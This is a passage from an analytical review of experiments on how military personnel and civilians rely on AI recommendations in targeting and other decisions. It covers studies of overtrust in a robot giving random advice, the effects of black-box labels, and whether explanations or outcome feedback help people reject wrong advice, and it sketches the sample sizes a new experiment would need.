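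The cadets' accounts differ from their measured behaviour. After watching blurred clips, they said that correct labels had helped their decisions in 37.7% of cases and that wrong labels had harmed them in 45.2%. Yet their decisions were no more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones. They also usually felt they had decided correctly, even when they had not. A military that evaluated the labels by asking users whether they helped would conclude that the labels made a difference, although the experiment detected none.

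An earlier pilot study by the same team suggested that labels influenced moral decisions, but these experiments did not confirm this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use a system that is right 80% of the time, which would give participants a reason both to use the labels and to check them.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In the experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had much less information. Each trial showed eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They gave an answer and rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.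 The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random. It agreed with half of their first answers and disagreed with the rest, whether or not those answers were correct. Participants received no feedback during the task.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
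| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants also reversed their decisions about whether to fire in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases where the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answers.

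The first experiment's figures imply that people abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones when the robot disagreed. Their relative self-reliance was therefore about 0.47, compared with estimates of 0.90 for the West Point cadets and 0.65 for the civilians in the aircraft task. The participants had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to prevent the robot from making their answers worse.

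The final accuracy of 41.3% in the second experiment is harder to accept. If people had switched equally often from right and wrong answers, about 45% of their final answers would have been correct. Holbrook and colleagues report that people switched less often when their first answer was right, which should have raised accuracy above 45%. The high switching rate may be correct, but the size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain.

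Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust and suggest that participants might have been suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time. However, even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time on about four trials in 12. Participants saw six disagreements, only slightly more than that. Following the robot made their decisions worse, but they had little information from which to realise this.

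People's doubt about their own answers seems to have mattered more than the robot's appearance. In the first experiment, people who switched had rated their initial confidence at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who kept their answers. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second experiment, people switched in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion only in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a humanlike robot. The robot's humanlike form therefore does not explain most of the effect, and the text box is closer to what an operator would see on a military display.

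Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". This fits the Israeli finding that people want more assurance when civilians may die, although Holbrook and colleagues did not vary the number of civilians at risk.

### Choosing between soldiers and civilians

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a decision with no right answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in command-and-control exercises, 41 with a humanlike robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then chose among five options in a hypothetical war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about four million.

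After making a first choice, participants received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of those advised by the robot, 48.8% changed their answer, compared with 47.6% of those advised by the human. Participants then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their first choice.

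The near-identical figures seem to conflict with the Israeli result, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference between robot and human is about 26 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a large preference for either. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot rule out that some changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. It shows that cadets readily changed their decisions about civilian deaths after receiving advice and often changed them back, but not whether the advice made those decisions better or worse.

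### Why the results differ

The studies compared different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Known right answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence from a system or from human officers | None reported | Fewer approvals for the system |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Correct, wrong or no AI labels | Yes | No significant effect |
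| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Answers before and after a robot's opinion | Yes | Most switched when it disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Answers before and after advice from a robot or a person | No | About half changed, with either adviser |

The Israeli and Holbrook results could both be true of the same person. For example, someone might abandon their own answer in 60% of disagreements with a machine and 75% of disagreements with a human analyst. Researchers who tested only the machine would conclude that this person trusted AI too much, while researchers who compared the two advisers would find an aversion to AI. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so their results cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to anyone.

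The studies also differed in how much evidence participants could judge for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory, which they could not check, and they usually followed the robot. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger, and the labels had no detectable effect. The Israeli personnel cared less about the source once they had more details about the target. A plausible explanation is that people depend on the source of advice mainly when they have little else to judge. If so, the labels should have had more influence when the Australian footage was blurred, but there was no measurable increase. However, only 27 cadets watched the blurred footage, and the labels they used were wrong half the time.

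If people depend on the source when evidence is thin, their opinion of it determines whether they follow or resist its advice. In Holbrook's second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The Australian researchers had warned their cadets about mistakes, and the cadets then saw several. The Israeli participants may have begun with doubts about AI targeting, from military experience or news of the war.

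The samples also differed, but these results do not show that military experience turns over-reliance into aversion, because every military sample in the table faced a different task from Holbrook's civilians. The aircraft experiment gave cadets and civilians the same task, and the cadets were more reluctant to change their answers regardless of who advised them. That differs from the Israeli result, which was a preference for human sources over AI.

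The stakes were imaginary in every study. Dzindolet predicted that people would rely less on automation when the consequences were serious. The Israeli finding about collateral damage fits this prediction, but Holbrook's does not, because most people followed a robot's random advice despite reminders about dead children. One difference is that the Israeli participants could avoid causing harm by withholding approval. Holbrook's participants could withdraw too, but if they had mistaken an enemy for an ally, the enemy would escape. For the Australian cadets, holding fire might leave a colleague exposed to a gunman. Expected civilian harm may therefore make people cautious about AI mainly when refusing its advice seems safer.

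AI advice could lead to more strikes even if officers approved a smaller share of the recommendations. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human list and 40% of the AI list, strikes would rise from 80 a year to about 7,300. He presents this as a theoretical concern, and argues that even lawful strikes on such a scale could erode the restraint armed forces show when they cannot attack every permissible target. The volume might also change how officers decide, because an officer with 50 new targets every day would have much less time for each one than the participants in the Australian and Holbrook experiments, who each judged 12 cases.

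## Does calling a system a black box change trust or reliance?

Civilians say they trust a system less when they read that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. It is unclear whether that description would also make an operator less likely to follow the system's advice. A limited search in October 2026 found no military experiment that gave two groups the same advice from the same system and told only one group that the system was a black box. The closest studies either changed something else or measured what people said instead of what they did.

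### Changing the model, the screen or the words

To find out whether opacity makes its air-defence operators more careful, an air force could run an experiment that changes the model, the display or only the briefing. Each experiment would test something different.

| What changes | Example | What could explain a difference in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A points score replaces a neural network | The two models make mistakes about different aircraft |
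| The screen | The network's output appears with or without the contribution of each input | Some operators have more information, and more to read |
| The words | The briefing does or does not mention that nobody can follow the network's steps | Operators react to the description |

Only changing the wording tests the effect of a label. If operators reject more advice from the neural network than from the points score, they may dislike opacity, or the network may have given them worse advice. If they reject more advice when the contributions are not shown, the reason may be that they had less evidence.

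*Black Box Warfare* compared an AI source with human officers and added source data to the screen, so despite its title, it did not test the effect of calling a system a black box. The aircraft-identification task changed only the description of the adviser, but that description concerned whether the adviser had been tested, not whether anyone could inspect its reasoning.

A label also gives an operator a different kind of information than an explanation does. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) points out that people who receive a bare recommendation can judge it only by their own expertise and by outside information, such as the system's accuracy. A black-box label is also outside information, and because it is the same for every aircraft, it cannot show which recommendation is wrong. It could still help operators catch mistakes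 if it made them check the radar plot or the original image more carefully.

### What civilians say about models nobody can inspect

For *In AI We Trust?*, IBM researchers Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate written descriptions of decisions that involved AI. Participants, recruited through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, each read one low-stakes scenario about planning a customer's meals and one high-stakes scenario about setting a prison sentence. Other details varied at random, including whether a person or the AI made the final decision and whether information about the model's training and accuracy would be available.

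In the sentence about interpretability, some participants read that anyone who examined the model could understand exactly why it made a decision, and others read that "one is not able to understand exactly why a decision was made". The sample scenarios in the paper do not contain the words "black box", so the experiment tested a description of an uninterpretable system rather than the phrase, which may have its own associations.

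| Average rating, from 1 to 4 | Described as interpretable | Described as not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Reliability | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Technical competence | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Personal attachment | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These differences are about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a single sentence of text. Participants trusted AI less with prison sentences than with meals, but the effect of interpretability did not differ significantly between the two. Even the interpretable systems scored slightly below the trustworthiness scale's midpoint of 2.5.

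The reliability result suggests that participants assumed a model nobody can inspect has other faults too. One of the two reliability questions asked whether the process would always give the same recommendation under the same conditions. An opaque model can be perfectly consistent, and nothing in the description suggested that this one was inconsistent. One participant wrote that the AI "could just be picking random items for all anyone knows".

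Ashoori and Weisz's figures do not clearly support their claim that interpretability is the most important factor for trust. Information about training and testing had a somewhat larger effect on trustworthiness than interpretability did, but one of the four trustworthiness questions was whether the decision maker needed more of that information, which would have inflated its effect. Interpretability had the larger effect on reliability.

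The experiment measured only attitudes. Participants received no recommendations to follow or reject. Many also answered as if they were the person being sentenced, not the judge. A defendant who cannot learn the reasons for a sentence has a grievance even if the sentence is correct, whereas an operator mainly needs to know whether the advice is right.

### What officers and soldiers say

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the survey, which was a conjoint experiment. In such experiments, people rate profiles whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. According to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, the officers were a convenience sample, and nearly 100 of them gave usable responses, for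 a total of more than 800 ratings.

Each officer read nine profiles of a new military technology that US Army forces had adopted in an imaginary war against a peer adversary. The profiles varied in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

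| Change in the profile | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| Some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Fewest to most civilian casualties | −0.31 |

The number of civilian deaths changed trust by more than one step on the original scale, and no other change in the table reached half a step. It made no measurable difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other country had adopted it.

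None of the nine features Lushenko varied was interpretability. In his review of earlier work on trust, he writes that users of black-box systems take a leap of faith, but his experiment does not test whether that worries officers. The features he varied describe machines that produce different results. An officer who trusts a more precise machine is responding to a claim about performance, and a test of a black-box label would have to hold that claim constant.

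The survey is also only loosely connected to decision support. Lushenko presents it as evidence about strategic decisions, but in his Modern War Institute article he presents it as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The survey's profiles fit the battlefield better because they describe technologies that may carry out strikes, not software that advises a commander.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology but measures it as a rating. He argues that his results contradict scholars who say that service members defer to machines uncritically. Ratings cannot establish whether they do, because an officer might report distrust of a system on a questionnaire and still accept its recommendations at the end of a long shift.

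In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at US universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This finding is also about attitudes, and these cadets were a different group from those in the West Point aircraft task.

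Soldiers do ask for explanations when researchers ask what they want. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, on autonomous weapons and battlefield robots. The soldiers wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, but also how accurate it is, how often it has succeeded and failed on similar missions, and how it performed in independent tests. They would learn from a black-box label that they cannot know how the system tells friend from foe, but they would learn nothing about its accuracy, mission record or test results.

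The soldiers' stated standards may also be a poor guide to what they would do. In written answers, they asked for at least 90% accuracy in identifying friend and foe. In separate questionnaires, the average confidence they required from an AI before acting was 70% to 80%. If the AI's confidence scores were well calibrated, acting on a score of 75% would mean being wrong one time in four. The two figures may not conflict, since some of the actions came early in the targeting process and only 32 people answered the confidence questionnaires. But they show how much a stated requirement can depend on the question asked.

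### Giving the AI a different role

*Bolts from the blue*, by Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), came closer to measuring action by running two crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision-support tool and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do without AI.

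Hesitating and asking for intelligence are actions, unlike reported uncertainty, which is an attitude. However, Whyte changed what the AI was allowed to do, which also changed the participants' job. Someone who has handed over authority may hesitate because they have lost control, even if they understand the system perfectly. It is unclear from the summary whether the extra intelligence led to better decisions or only to slower ones.

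The VCU Wilder School describes a related simulation in which the AI belonged to the attacker. Almost 700 emergency-management and national-security professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. Whyte told some that human hackers were responsible, some that the hackers had help from AI, and others that a "strategic" AI program was directing the attack. Those told that AI was directing the attack were more hesitant, doubted their training and tended to ask for more intelligence.

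If the attack was otherwise the same, describing the attacker as a machine changed little more than the wording, and it affected behaviour. But knowing who is attacking differs from knowing how an adviser reasons. People may have been cautious because they expected an attack run by a machine to develop faster or in unfamiliar ways.

A small group in that simulation reacted the opposite way. They believed that AI could eventually replace their profession, and they took risks and acted against their training. Whyte did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about these people may explain their behaviour. Still, a black-box label could also produce opposite reactions. If it made some operators check more and others give up on checking, the average might show no effect.

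### Descriptions that measured what people did

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises an experiment in which participants used a simulated decision aid that made either half as many or twice as many mistakes as people had made unaided. After seeing it make mistakes, participants distrusted even the more accurate aid and relied more on themselves, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The details match the Fort Sill studies that Dzindolet's team published in 2003.

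Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can help people recognise the next one, as when an operator learns that it confuses tree shadows with people. But it can also make mistakes seem excusable, so people might rely more on an aid that performs worse than they do. A black-box label doesn't explain mistakes. If explaining errors restores reliance, an operator who has seen a mistake and knows that nobody can explain it might rely on the system less. The experiment did not test that. According to the review, participants rated their own reliance, so part of the effect may be in what they reported rather than in how much they relied on the aid.

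What people are told about a system can also have no effect on how they treat it. Scientific American describes a civilian game in which people did not treat a bot as they would a human partner, although its strategy was better for both sides. In a further experiment, the researchers told players that people did better if they treated the bot as human, but this did not change the players' behavior. The game measured behavior, but players were choosing how to deal with a partner, not whether to accept advice.

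In Holbrook's drone task, every participant heard that the robot could make mistakes, and most still followed it when it disagreed with them. The experiment had no comparison group without the warning, so it cannot show whether the warning reduced how often participants followed the robot in those cases.

### What a label might do

One prediction is that a black-box label prompts operators to check the system's advice. Because they know they cannot examine the model's reasoning, they may return to the evidence, such as the original image or a second sensor. They would then follow wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before, provided they can understand the evidence and have enough time to look at it.

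Operators may also discount all of a model's advice if they assume, as the civilians in the 2019 survey seem to have done, that a model nobody can inspect is also incompetent. They would then make fewer commission errors, but would also reject more advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

The label may also have no effect, especially under time pressure. An operator with ten seconds to identify an aircraft cannot do much with a general warning, and one who sees the label on every screen may stop reading it. People miss details even without a deadline. About 31% of the people Ashoori and Weisz first recruited wrongly answered at least one of four questions about scenarios they had just read.

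di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, give a reason to doubt that more effort always means better checking. They ran three experiments on how people respond to unexpected suggestions from an opaque AI. When participants' own assumptions about a task had unexpectedly failed, they were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, but also more likely to work at explaining it. Some of those who worked at it stopped trying to solve the problem and looked for reasons why the AI might be right, ignoring other clues. The third experiment found signs that this could harm performance when the suggestion was wrong.

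The researchers did not vary how the system was labelled, and their participants were not operators. But an operator who reads "black box" might react the same way and spend the extra time imagining what the system had detected. The operator would then follow wrong advice more often, despite taking longer and feeling more careful.

Commission errors alone cannot show whether operators are checking the system's advice or rejecting all of it. Suppose operators judge 2,000 aircraft as friendly or hostile. The system is right in 80% of cases, the operators' first answers are right in 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree with the system 700 times, and it will be right in 400 of those cases.

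| Effect of the label | Follow right advice, of 400 | Follow wrong advice, of 300 | Correct final answers, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (50%) | 54 (18%) | 446 |
| Prompts checking | 200 (50%) | 39 (13%) | 461 |
| Causes blanket rejection | 144 (36%) | 39 (13%) | 405 |

In both lower rows, the label prevents 15 commission errors. With blanket rejection, the operators also lose 56 useful corrections, so they get 41 fewer right answers than they would without the label. A researcher who counted only commission errors would call the label equally successful in both cases.

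### An experiment that would test the label

Researchers could show two groups of operators the same advice from the same opaque system on the same screen. One group's briefing would include a sentence such as "Nobody can inspect how this system reaches its conclusions." The other group's would include a neutral sentence of similar length, perhaps about the system's hardware. Both sentences would be true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

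Both briefings should also state how often the system has been right in similar cases. Otherwise, operators might guess the system's accuracy from the label, and the experiment would measure the effect of that guess. Another group could read a general reminder to check the advice, which would show whether calling the system a black box has any effect beyond that of an ordinary warning.

Another group could see an empty explanation, such as "classified as hostile because it matches the hostile category", which adds no information about the aircraft. If these operators followed more of the system's advice than the others did, whether or not the advice was correct, the appearance of a reason would be enough to increase their reliance.

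Operators would answer before and after seeing the advice, and the software would record how long they took and whether they opened the original image. Operators who check the advice should open more images and make fewer commission errors, while rarely rejecting good advice. Those who reject all advice could do so without opening any images.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that without the label, operators give up a right answer for wrong advice 18% of the time, close to the estimated rate at which civilians followed wrong advice in the aircraft task, and that the label lowers this to 13%. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

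n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.18 and p₂ is 0.13. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1131) / 0.0025 ≈ 820.

These 820 decisions are only those in which the operator started with the right answer and the system gave wrong advice. In the example of 2,000 aircraft, that happened in 15% of cases, so each group would have to judge about 5,500 aircraft to produce 820 such decisions.

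If each person makes several of these decisions, the total must rise, because a person who follows wrong advice once is more likely to do so again. The usual correction is to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of useful decisions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2.

| Useful decisions per person | Aircraft each person judges | Useful decisions per group | People per group |
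|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 | 820 | 820 |
| 5 | about 33 | 1,476 | 296 |
| 10 | about 67 | 2,296 | 230 |
| 20 | about 133 | 3,936 | 197 |

Having each person judge more aircraft reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns, and the experiment always needs at least 164 people per group. Participants may also tire or learn the system's weaknesses during long sessions, which would change the behaviour under study.

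The effect of a label may be harder to detect in military participants because they follow wrong advice less often than civilians do. The West Point cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time. If a label reduced that rate by the same proportion, to 6%, researchers would need nearly 2,000 independent decisions per group to detect the change. The aircraft study had only 236 cadets in total.

Testing whether time pressure cancels the effect would take four groups, one for each combination of label or no label and deadline or no deadline. If the label lowered the rate from 18% to 13% without a deadline and had no effect with one, detecting the difference between those two effects would take about 1,750 independent decisions in each group, or roughly 7,000 in all.

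## Do explanations help operators reject wrong advice?

An explanation can expose a mistake in a recommendation or make the recommendation easier to accept. Experiments with intelligence professionals and civilians have often found that explanations affect people's reliance on advice, sometimes increasing it and sometimes reducing it. There is much less evidence that explanations help people identify wrong advice. In one series of experiments, people were better at identifying wrong advice when they could see the conditions in which the system was working.

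### Alerts on a drone network

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations of a model that looks for cyberattacks on drones by combining network traffic with data on the drone's movements. The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the researchers do not describe them as drone operators. Each participant judged whether the system's verdict was right for the same 20 alerts. It was right for 14 of them.

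One group saw only the system's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and a tool for changing an input and rerunning the model. A third could ask a chatbot built on the language model Llama 3.1 about the same evidence. Participants answered before using their interface and again afterwards. The researchers included some alerts on which the system was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, so participants could not rely on its confidence score to tell whether it was right.

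| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy. But someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot users and slightly less than the dashboard users.

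The averages allow a rough estimate of where the improvement came from, assuming that rejecting a wrong verdict counted as a correct answer. The group without explanations rejected 26% of the 20 verdicts, or 5.2, and got 12.4 answers right, 1.6 fewer than the 14 it would have got by accepting everything. It must have rejected about 3.4 right verdicts and 1.8 wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following.

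| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts rejected, of 14 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, of 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

By this estimate, the explanations improved accuracy only because people rejected good advice less often. Dashboard users caught as many of the system's mistakes as people with no explanation, and chatbot users caught fewer.

Relative self-reliance fell by half, which makes the dashboard look worse than that. But this measure leaves out people who first agreed with a wrong verdict and then rejected it after looking at the dashboard. If there were enough of them, they would have offset the people who gave up a right answer.

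With about 19 people in each group, only the largest differences are reliable. The drop in self-reliance from 0.57 to 0.11 is nearly four standard errors, but the gap between dashboard and chatbot is only about one and a half. Nguyen and colleagues tested the three groups together, not in pairs, so they have not established that a chatbot is worse than a dashboard. They suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without looking at the underlying data, but participants rated their trust in the two almost equally, at 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard.

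The kind of evidence may matter more than how people reached it. An auditor can know which features raised an alert without knowing whether the traffic came from an attack.

### Imagery analysts and editors

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments that Hood ran with people who do similar work for a living, while he was a research fellow at the US National Intelligence University. In one, 75 imagery analysts with an average of about eight years' experience began counting four-door sedans in four blurred satellite images, and 47 finished.

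Some analysts saw only the AI's count. Others saw a table of statistics for six models and had to find the recommended count themselves by looking for the model with the lowest scores on two measures of fit. Hood calls the table the more explainable format. Analysts with the table missed the true count by an average of 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for those with only the AI's count.

However, the table explained very little about the image. It did not mark the vehicles that the AI had counted, so an analyst could not use it to find a hatchback that the AI had mistaken for a sedan. It did show that the models disagreed. Their counts on the sample screen ranged from 4 to 26, which would give anyone a reason to count carefully.

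The table did not make analysts more engaged. Hood measured engagement by the share who finished, which was 58% with the table and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. He suggests that the table improved their cognitive performance instead. However, if less careful analysts were more likely to quit when they saw the table, their absence could explain part of the improvement.

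The experiment also had no fixed set of wrong recommendations for analysts to reject. The AI's counts varied at random around the true number, and Hood measured reliance as the distance between the analyst's count and the AI's. That distance averaged 5.0 cars with the table and 6.0 without, a difference that could again be due to chance. The measure is also hard to interpret. Because the AI's counts centred on the true number, an analyst who counts more accurately will usually land closer to the AI's count, even without reading it.

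The monograph gives conflicting accounts of which group said it relied on the AI more. For the first experiment, the opening summary says it was the group with more explainable recommendations, but the results section gives that group the lower average (3.35 with the table and 3.72 without, on a seven-point scale). For the second, the text gives the higher average to the group with the bare recommendation (3.90 against 3.30), but an appendix that breaks the averages down by group gives it to the group with the table. The appendix's figures fit the number of people in each group, so the labels in the text are probably reversed. In both experiments, the difference in what people said did not match a measurable difference in how closely they followed the AI.

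For the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who counted spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. He let half of them choose between the bare count and the table, and assigned the rest to one or the other. The figures below are the average distance from the true count, from an appendix. (The main text prints the averages for self-reported reliance in their place.)

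| | Bare count | Table of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the format | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Chose the format | 3.4 | 3.5 |

People who chose the bare count did almost as well as people with the table, and much better than people who were given the bare count without a choice. Of the 55 people who chose a format and finished, 38 had picked the bare count. People were also more likely to finish when they had a choice (89%, compared with 45% of those without one).

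Because of dropouts, only 14 people finished in each of the two groups without a choice, so a few poor counters could have produced the 4.8. Having a choice did not measurably change how closely people followed the AI, so Hood suggests that those who had one did better by working harder at the task. An agency might want that benefit, but it is different from getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

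Another pair of Hood's experiments, with online participants, shows that presentation alone can affect how often people accept an AI's advice. Participants decided whether to produce imaginary films after seeing a poster and an AI's recommendation, given either in words ("likely") or as a percentage. Hood led some of them to think they were novices. In the first experiment, these people accepted an average of 4.9 recommendations when the format changed after the practice rounds and 3.8 when it stayed the same, even though the change gave them no new information about the films.

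### Showing the steps of a readable model

In the drone and imagery tasks, participants could not inspect the system's own workings. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues) used a model that a person can follow and varied how much of it people saw.

The 609 online participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing the demand. In each of 30 rounds, most first entered their own figure and then chose between it and an AI's. The AI used past sales to adjust its recommendation in a few simple steps. Some participants received the recommendation with only general information about AI. Others also read why the model worked as it did, saw a decision tree showing how it reached each figure, or received both explanations. Another group saw the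 AI's running profit beside their own.

| What participants saw with the advice | Rounds in which they took it |
|---|---|
| No details of the model | 45.2% |
| Why it works as it does | 46.5% |
| How it reached the figure | 39.9% |
| Both explanations | 35.7% |
| Its running profit | 48.2% |

Participants who saw both explanations took the advice less often than those who saw none (p = 0.015). The evidence of a drop is weaker for those who saw only the steps (p = 0.074). Rejecting the advice was usually a mistake in the long run, because the AI out-earned over 90% of participants. On average, they would have made about 10% more profit by always following its advice.

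Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who saw the model's steps thought they could do the calculation better themselves. Every group that received advice got it from the same readable model, and the people who saw most of its reasoning used its advice least. This casts some doubt on the hope that making models readable will lead people to rely on them as much as they should. However, the experiment included no faulty recommendations, and those people might have been the first to notice if the model had failed.

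Participants in this task relied on the AI more when demand was erratic, even though they trusted it less. They took its figure in 48.3% of rounds, compared with 37.5% when demand was steady, but their trust in it afterwards averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8. This may be because they had even less confidence in their own guesses.

### Explanations against outcomes

The bread sellers could see how each day turned out. Most operators who receive an explanation do not get feedback that quickly, and feedback may affect reliance more than the explanation does.

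*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites conflicting earlier results on explanations and reliance. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice in one study but not in another. In a third, clinical study, users followed a decision-support system more readily when it provided explanations. All three studies concern how far people followed advice. A doctor who follows a system more readily will also follow its errors more readily, unless the explanation reveals them.

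The researchers then compared explanations with feedback in two experiments with 1,511 online participants. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They judged each couple alone, then again with an AI's estimate. One group saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's estimates in general, another saw a chart for that particular couple, and a third saw no chart. Half of each group also learned after each answer whether the couple had wanted to meet again.

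Feedback raised the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The four estimates for the charts ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, and none was robust to the researchers' checks. The charts may still have had a small effect, since all four estimates were positive. Combining charts with feedback had no detectable extra benefit.

Giving the advice more weight did little to improve accuracy. Feedback reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. Weight of advice also cannot show whether anyone got better at rejecting bad estimates.

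Feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. People were especially likely to go against the AI after its advice had made an earlier answer worse. That is a poor rule when outcomes are uncertain, because even if the AI is well calibrated, three in ten of the couples it gives a 70% chance will decline a second date.

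Ahn and colleagues measured error as the distance between the prediction and an outcome of 0 or 1, so going beyond the advice could sometimes reduce a person's average error. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of an outcome of 1. Someone who answers 70% will be off by 0.42 on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while someone who answers 100% will be off by 0.30. Some of the gain from feedback may therefore have come from more extreme answers rather than better judgement about when the AI was wrong.

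### Describing the situation instead of the model

An operator can also check advice against the conditions in which the system produced it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Civilians played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing. Everyone saw charts of the proposed descent, including its speed and heating. Some also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.

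In the second of two phases, the AI gave the right recommendation 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Nobody told the 90 participants about this weakness. Those who could see the conditions agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations significantly less often than the others (p = 0.0006), but they still agreed with about 40% of them. Their trust in the AI's abilities did not differ significantly from that of the other participants.

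This is more direct evidence about wrong advice than the speed-dating study provides, but final agreement with the AI combines two possible benefits. Participants who saw the weather may have rejected the AI's mistakes, or they may have made fewer mistakes of their own that matched the AI's. They also reported more effort and mental demand, although they faced no deadline.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, then compared this background information with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice. They used data from 180 people in four groups, who had the background, the explanation, both or neither. People with the background and people with the explanation agreed with the AI about equally often overall, but those with the background over-relied on it less and were better at identifying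 the conditions in which it failed. If they followed less of the wrong advice but about as much advice overall, they must also have followed more of the right advice.

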